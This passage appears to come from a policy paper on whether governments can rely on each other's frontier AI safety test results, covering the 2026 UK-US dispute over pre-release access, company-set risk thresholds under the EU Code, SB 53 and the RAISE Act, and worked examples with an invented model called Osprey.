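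The ally could not calculate R₂(x), because it would not have x. It could still treat the conclusion as evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on the secret test's accuracy. Suppose the ally initially puts the chance that Osprey is dangerous at 10%, and the test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, an all-clear lowers the chance to about 2%. If it catches only 40%, an all-clear lowers the chance to just under 7%.

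A warning, by contrast, would be useful from either test. It would raise the chance that Osprey is dangerous to 64% if it came from the 80% test and to 47% if it came from the 40% test. Most governments would probably want to act in either case. An ally can therefore make considerable use of a secret warning even if it knows little about the test, but it should be careful with a secret all-clear.

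The testing government could help the ally without revealing the tasks, for example by sharing how several well-known older models scored on the same secret test. The ally could then run its own tests on those models and see whether the results roughly agreed. Officials with the right security clearance could also read the logs in the testing country. Classified data may therefore reach a close ally, but probably not most members of the Network.

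The ally could best check a secret conclusion by running its own tests on the model. It would need no permission to test a model that anyone can download, but the American review covers only closed models. The ally would therefore need the developer's cooperation, and possibly that of the developer's government.

### The access dispute

In September 2026 Britain temporarily lost this check. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had left the British institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. Anthropic said the new model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

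Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for American reviews to come before British tests. It cited a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, according to the Reuters account carried in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

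The American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, "because they're American companies". The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the joint tests of 2024 or with the British tests of Mythos earlier in 2026. The stated reason was about who should go first and included no criticism of British testing. But the order matters to Britain too, because its power stations and hospitals also need securing.

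On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relays the story from Reuters, says the White House and the two companies had not yet responded to requests for comment. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so the gap in access to that model was at least a month, rather than the 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri count.

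A government that promises to accept foreign test data, or to run its own tests and share the results, needs access to the data or the models. During the dispute, Britain had one of the best-equipped AI institutes in the world but could not test the newest American models before release. Its knowledge of them depended on what the companies published and what American officials chose to share. This problem hardly arises under MAD, because a company that wants to sell a chemical abroad has to give the foreign regulator its studies; Britain had no such rule for AI models.

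### The partnership between Britain and Canada

Two days after the reported reversal, Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. According to the UK Cabinet Office's announcement, they will set up regular exchanges on the abilities of frontier models, emerging risks and testing methods. The two governments are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations, and they don't promise to accept each other's test results or conclusions.

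Under the announcement, the two countries will improve how they share information, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence for decades. The announcement doesn't define "reporting", which could mean anything from a one-page warning to full test logs. Intelligence services often protect their sources by sharing an assessment without all the evidence behind it, so Canada may well receive some British findings only as conclusions.

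The two governments are also exploring staff exchanges, which could partly solve this problem. A Canadian tester seconded to the British institute could read the prompts and logs of a sensitive test in London, then tell colleagues in Ottawa how far to trust the result.

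## One AI test result under different thresholds and risk tolerances

A government that has the complete record of a foreign AI test still has to decide what the result means under its own rules. The argument for accepting only test data depends on the assumption that these rules differ because each government sets its own capability thresholds and risk tolerance. But the European, Californian and New York rules for advanced AI largely leave both choices to companies.

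### Who sets the thresholds

A company can show that it meets the EU AI Act's safety duties for the most advanced models by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Every signatory must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. For each risk, the company defines its own tiers of measurable model ability and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It can release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable after adding a safety margin.

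The Code doesn't specify the score at which a tier begins. Two companies could set their cyber tiers at 30% and 50% on the same test and both comply, provided they justified their choices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that companies must set the tiers in advance, so they can't simply loosen them when a release is due. But the Code lets companies update their frameworks if they record the reasons, which weakens this protection.

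The company must report its results and reasoning to the EU's AI Office before release, and officials there don't have to agree with them. The Commission's powers to demand information, access models and recall them were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws now require identical safety frameworks and define catastrophic risk in the same way, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

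That definition is the closest either law comes to setting a risk tolerance. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. It doesn't specify how likely such an incident can be before a company has to hold a model back.

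| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets capability thresholds | The company | The company | The company |
| Who first judges whether the risk is acceptable | The company, using criteria set in advance | The company | The company |
| What the company discloses | Detailed report to the AI Office | Public framework and a report on each model | Public framework and a report on each model |
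| What authorities can do | Demand information, get access to models, recall them | Fine a company up to $1 million per violation of its own framework | Seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including breaches of the company's own framework |

Under both state laws, a company that sets a cautious threshold and ignores it is in more legal trouble than one that sets a lenient threshold and follows it. On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), but enforcing the act mostly means holding companies to what they have published.

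The rules also differ on hacking. The EU Code covers models that make sophisticated attacks much easier for criminals, while the New York definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. Suppose Osprey, the invented model from the beginning, can't attack a company by itself but turns a mediocre hacker into a good one. European officials would want to know about that risk, but it falls outside the cyber part of the New York definition. A finding that Osprey poses no catastrophic risk under New York law could therefore be correct but useless to European officials.

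For AI, companies set most of the thresholds, and the same thresholds apply wherever a model is offered. The claim that differing government thresholds stand in the way of accepting conclusions therefore needs correcting. New York could easily accept a Californian finding that a company had complied, because the two laws are so similar. But the finding would show only that the company had kept its own promises, so New York would be adopting the company's risk tolerance rather than California's.

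### What the companies have chosen

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the published thresholds of three leading developers in July 2026. The table paraphrases the thresholds.

| Company | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons, lower threshold | Biological weapons, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Significantly helps expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond past catastrophes (since reworded) |
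| Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| OpenAI | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: does so against hardened targets with little or no human help | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering work without human help |

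OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google's threshold depends on how much harm would follow. A model with the same test results at both companies could therefore reach OpenAI's High level but not Google's threshold.

Something similar happened in April 2026 with two models tested on the same simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as High, added safeguards and set up a programme of trusted access. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so Mythos triggered nothing under it despite succeeding more often. Anterola and colleagues present this as a failure of uncoordinated thresholds. But Anthropic did restrict Mythos, though a foreign government could not have predicted that by reading the company's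 framework.

The biological thresholds are closer in wording, at least at the lower level, but the companies differ more in how they handle doubt. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that it met the threshold. Anthropic has provisionally treated its leading models as over its lower threshold since May 2025, and says it is hard to be confident either way. Google judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. The models may have differed, or Google may have required more evidence before acting, much as food regulators did with titanium dioxide.

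Companies also revise their thresholds. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that many models already gave the kind of help described in its higher biological threshold, if read literally, but that a literal reading did not capture the risk it cared about. It revised that threshold on 26 May, according to its list of changes, and issued another version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 8 July. A government that relied on a finding that a model was "below the higher threshold" would need to know which version of the policy the company had used.

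Risk tolerances are harder to compare because companies rarely state them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scoring involves judgment, and the standard is demanding for such a young industry. Still, a receiving government can't check whether T₁ ≤ T₂ if T₁ hasn't been stated.

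There is also no agreed way to calculate R. The EU Code requires "state of the art" methods of risk modelling but doesn't define them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts have no consensus on which methods those are. A company can also express its estimate as a number, a range of probabilities or a word such as "moderate". Two governments comparing such estimates might not be able to tell which is higher.

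### An invented result under three rules

All the numbers in this example are invented. Testers give Osprey 30 attack tasks and it completes 12, or 40%. Thirty tasks is a small sample, so they also calculate a 95% Wilson interval, a range that works reasonably well for small samples. If p is the share of tasks completed, n the number of tasks and z = 1.96, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

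For 12 out of 30 this gives about 25% to 58%.

Three jurisdictions receive the same result and must decide whether to act, for example by requiring more safeguards. Jurisdiction A acts when the estimate reaches 50%, B when the upper end of the interval reaches 50%, and C when the estimate reaches 30%. The table also shows what each would do after a larger test and a smaller one.

| Result | A: estimate of 50% | B: upper bound of 50% | C: estimate of 30% |
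|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 30 (40%, interval 25% to 58%) | Does not act | Acts | Acts |
| 40 of 100 (40%, interval 31% to 49.8%) | Does not act | Does not act | Acts |
| 2 of 8 (25%, interval 7% to 59%) | Does not act | Acts | Does not act |

A, B and C all accept Osprey's score on the original test, but only B and C act. A and B agree on how much ability is too much, but they disagree about whether to act when a small test leaves doubt that a model is below that level. Another 70 tasks with the same success rate would lead them to the same decision. More testing would not settle the disagreement between A and C, which is about whether a model that completes 40% of such tasks needs more safeguards.

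The interval covers only the chance variation from which tasks the testers chose. It doesn't cover weak elicitation, which the joint tests of 2024 showed can change a score by more than the interval suggests. B's rule therefore gives more protection than A's against errors from small samples, but no more against errors from bad prompts or missing tools.

### From a score to expected harm

Officials can't get from 40% of test tasks to a risk without knowing who will use Osprey and what they will do with it. Suppose the first government estimates that criminals who have access to Osprey will make 200 serious attack attempts a year. The model raises their chance of success by 2 percentage points, each successful attack costs $5 million, and the company's safeguards stop half of the extra successes. Writing N for attempts, d for the added chance of success, h for the harm per success and s for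 the share that safeguards stop, the expected harm is

R = N × d × h × (1 − s) = 200 × 0.02 × $5 million × 0.5 = $10 million a year.

A government with a tolerance of $15 million a year would accept this, but one with a tolerance of $5 million would not, even if the two governments agree on every number in the formula.

The two governments may well disagree on the numbers, though. Getting from the test score to the 2 percentage points took a judgment about how success on tasks relates to success against real companies, which have staff watching for intruders and may or may not have fixed their software. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 4 points, the expected harm could be $5 million to $20 million, a range that includes both governments' tolerances.

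Very different harms can also produce the same average loss. An average of $10 million a year could mean two successful attacks that cost $5 million each, or a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion disaster. Many governments would insure against the first risk but forbid the second. Only the $10 billion disaster is large enough to meet the definition in the American state laws.

### What a verdict leaves out

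If the government with the $15 million tolerance announces only that Osprey's risk is acceptable, the government with the $5 million tolerance learns only that the foreign estimate was no higher than $15 million. The estimate could have been $1 million or $14 million, so the second government can't tell whether it would agree.

If the first government also publishes its estimate and the four numbers behind it, the second can substitute its own number of attempts and cost per attack. It can also calculate that safeguards stopping 75% of the extra successes, instead of half, would reduce the harm to $5 million, and it could then approve Osprey on that condition. If it had only the verdict, it would have to reject the model, trust the foreign government or start the assessment again.

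The same problem arises with a threshold. If A reports only that it did not act, C knows that the score was below 50%, but not whether it was below C's own threshold of 30%. C would need only the score to decide. B would also need the number of tasks, because its decision depends on the width of the interval.

A verdict also depends on how people will use the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. Without that context, a foreign official can't tell whether the argument applies in their own country.

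The reports that companies send to the EU's AI Office contain much of what a receiving government would need. They include the test results, how the testers elicited and scored them, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and an explanation of why the company considers the risk acceptable. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold. These conditions are especially useful to another government, which could compare them with its own.

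But these reports are confidential. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions while respecting trade secrets. In the United States, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's act lets the state's new AI office give other government bodies incident reports and summaries of the risks of companies' internal use of models, but it doesn't specify whether those bodies can be foreign.

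### When a stricter foreign clearance is enough

There is still a case in which a receiving government can safely use a foreign clearance without redoing the assessment. It needs three things to be true at once:

R₂ ≤ R₁ ≤ T₁ ≤ T₂.

The foreign clearance means that the foreign risk estimate, R₁, is no higher than the foreign government's risk tolerance, T₁. The receiving government can rely on this result if its own tolerance, T₂, is at least as high as T₁ and the risk in its jurisdiction, R₂, is no higher than R₁. For R₂ to be no higher than R₁, the model must be the same version, people must not be more exposed to it, and the safeguards must be at least as good. If these conditions hold, then R₂ ≤ R₁ ≤ T₁ ≤ T₂, and the receiving government would have cleared the model itself.

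The foreign rule has to be stricter in every respect, not only in its threshold. In the example, A can rely on a clearance from C, and also on one from B, because an upper bound is never lower than the estimate. B can't always rely on C, even though C's 30% threshold is lower than B's 50%, because C's rule makes no allowance for small samples. After the test with eight tasks, C clears Osprey and B does not. C can't rely on B either, as the test with 100 tasks shows.

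Strictness also depends on testing quality. If C's testers stopped early and elicited a score of 25% from a model that A's testers would have brought to 55%, C would clear a model that A would stop. The EU Code requires companies to match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. A receiving government could set the same condition for foreign tests, and would also need to check that the foreign assessment covered every risk the government cares about.

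A government can sometimes rely on another's clearance even when their exposure differs. Suppose the government with the $5 million tolerance clears Osprey after the company improves its safeguards to stop 75% of the extra successes, reducing expected harm to exactly $5 million. A government with a $15 million tolerance can rely on that clearance if its own risk is no more than three times as high. With the same safeguards, it could face 600 attempts a year, but not 800, which would mean expected harm of $20 million. In general, the second government needs R₂/R₁ ≤ T₂/T₁, where R is each government's risk and T is its tolerance.

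The receiving government can use that margin only if it knows the foreign estimate and tolerance. If it knows only that the foreign rule is stricter, it should insist that exposure and safeguards match. It should also check which safeguards the company uses in the receiving country. If the company went back to the weaker ones there, the expected harm would be $20 million even with only 400 attempts a year.

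The EU Code has a similar rule for reliance between models rather than governments. A company can do less work on a new model if that model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must not create materially different ways for harm to happen or score higher on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible increases. The company must also know of no difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that shows its largest model is safe and then applies similar safeguards to a smaller one.

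Governments that copy that rule should avoid its weaknesses. A model that went on sale before the Code's publication can serve as a reference without undergoing the Code's full assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the missing work. A government that depends on a foreign clearance should hear of a problem, and be able to act on it, much sooner than that.

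New York law allows reliance on a stricter outside rule, but only for incident reporting. The state's AI office can let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. These companies must still send the state copies of their reports, and breaking the federal rule becomes a violation of state law. If the federal rule no longer qualifies, the office must withdraw its acceptance. This is a good model for accepting foreign clearances because the state still receives the information and can withdraw its acceptance. However, "substantially equivalent" is looser than the exception derived above, since a rule can be equivalent overall but weaker in the respect that matters.

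Few governments could use the exception now, because there are few official clearances to rely on. The British and American institutes don't issue verdicts. Under the EU Code, the company makes the first judgment and sends it to the AI Office. If the office doesn't object, that isn't a finding that the model is safe.

### When harm crosses borders

One could object that this attention to national conditions comes from chemicals and makes less sense for AI. A dye that pollutes an Australian river doesn't harm Canadians, but a criminal anywhere can use an AI model to attack a hospital in another country. If anyone can download the model, the hospital's government can't prevent the attack by refusing to approve it. Stelling and colleagues note that some possible harms, such as those from AI-enabled biological weapons, could be global. On this view, all countries face roughly the same R, so one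 good assessment should serve them all.

The EU Code partly reflects this reasoning. It requires companies to protect their models from theft, but exempts any model that is less capable than one already free to download. Securing such a model would achieve little, because thieves could download the better one instead.

But countries that face the same attackers may suffer different amounts of harm. Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year against each of two countries. Osprey adds 1 percentage point to the attackers' chance of success in the first country, where companies update their software promptly, and 4 points in the second, where updates are slow. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected harm is $5 million in the first country and $20 million in the second. The second country would be unwise to adopt the first one's conclusion just because both can download the same model.

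Countries share biological risk more fully, because a disease can spread far from where someone made it. National measures still matter at some stages. A country that screens orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a biological weapon on its territory. Screening also helps protect other countries, but it can't protect the country itself from an outbreak that starts abroad.

Cross-border harm can also make a foreign verdict less trustworthy. Suppose Osprey's $10 million of expected harm is the worldwide total, with $2 million falling on the testing jurisdiction and $8 million on everyone else. A government that counts only domestic harm and tolerates up to $5 million will clear the model. Other countries that rely on this clearance would be using a judgment that left out most of the harm, including all of their own. Before relying on a clearance, a country should ask whether the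 foreign government counted harm outside its own borders.

AI models aren't always released globally. At first, Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of American organisations. When a model runs only on a company's computers, the company can limit who uses it and apply different safeguards in different countries, so exposure can vary between countries as much as it does for chemicals. Some chemicals also cross borders. For PCBs, OECD members made a joint decision rather than adopting one another's decisions.

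The objection is much stronger for models that anyone can download. If jurisdiction A lets a company publish Osprey's weights (the numbers that make up the model), Osprey will be available in B and C whatever their own thresholds are. In effect, the most lenient government with power over the release decides for the others. B and C would benefit more from influence over A's threshold than from the right to reach their own conclusions later. They would still need A's test data, because it could show which attacks the model is good at and which systems to fix first.

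### A common minimum threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose a way for companies to share thresholds without giving up their own. All companies would accept a common minimum threshold and a common way of measuring it, but any company could set a stricter one. Governments could use the same approach.

To estimate expected harm, the proposal takes each kind of attack and multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. It multiplies the total by a factor for how the company releases the model. Public access through the company's servers counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and a downloadable model can count as more because users can remove its safeguards. A model with the same test scores might therefore be acceptable for use inside the company but unacceptable as a download.

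For a model with the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, the calculation gives about $68 billion of added cyber harm a year under public access. To get below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. These figures are very uncertain because they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, within a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and many of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. The calculation also leaves out defenders' own use of AI. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing, but removing all of them would still leave about $18 billion, well above $1 billion. The comparison with $1 billion is imperfect, because the state laws apply that figure to a single incident and the calculation covers a whole year.

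The researchers base their minimum cyber threshold on attack completion rather than on these dollar figures. They would require extra safeguards once a model completes the entire 32-step attack at a rate "distinguishable from zero", with a fixed number of attempts and a fixed limit on how much text the model can process. No model released before 2026 had done this. They apply the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval rather than to the score, so that one lucky run doesn't trigger the safeguards.

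This safeguard doesn't work as intended, because the type of interval the researchers chose has a lower end above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so a single lucky run would still trigger the rule. Requiring a lower end of at least 1% would fix this, since the model would then need two successes in ten. But someone would have to defend the choice of 1%, and the researchers picked zero partly to avoid such arguments.

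The fixed limit on text also means that a model below the minimum could still be harmful. In earlier tests on the same network, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt within the limit might succeed with more tokens, which a well-funded attacker could afford.

If governments agreed on such a minimum, they could accept each other's warnings fairly easily, even if they never agreed on what counts as safe. Suppose A's rule, an estimate of 50%, became the minimum for all three jurisdictions. If A found that Osprey had reached it, B and C would have to act too, because the same result would already have triggered their own rules. If A found that Osprey was below it, B and C would learn much less, since they might still want to act. A warning is useful to governments stricter than the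 one issuing it, while a clearance is useful to more lenient ones.

The researchers found too little evidence to set a minimum for biological weapons. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model can supply knowledge, but an attacker also needs materials, laboratory skill and a way to spread the agent. There is no agreed test of how much AI helps with the last steps. For AI that automates AI research, the researchers propose watching for a break in the overall rate of AI progress instead of estimating harm.

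Nobody could enforce a common minimum yet. An outside tester could repeat the simulated attack, but checking a company's claims about its safeguards would require records of how often people break them, how well the company verifies its users and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the EU Code or a successor to SB 53 could eventually provide the legal power to demand these records. A government could also make them a condition of access to its own market, without waiting for other governments to agree on a threshold.
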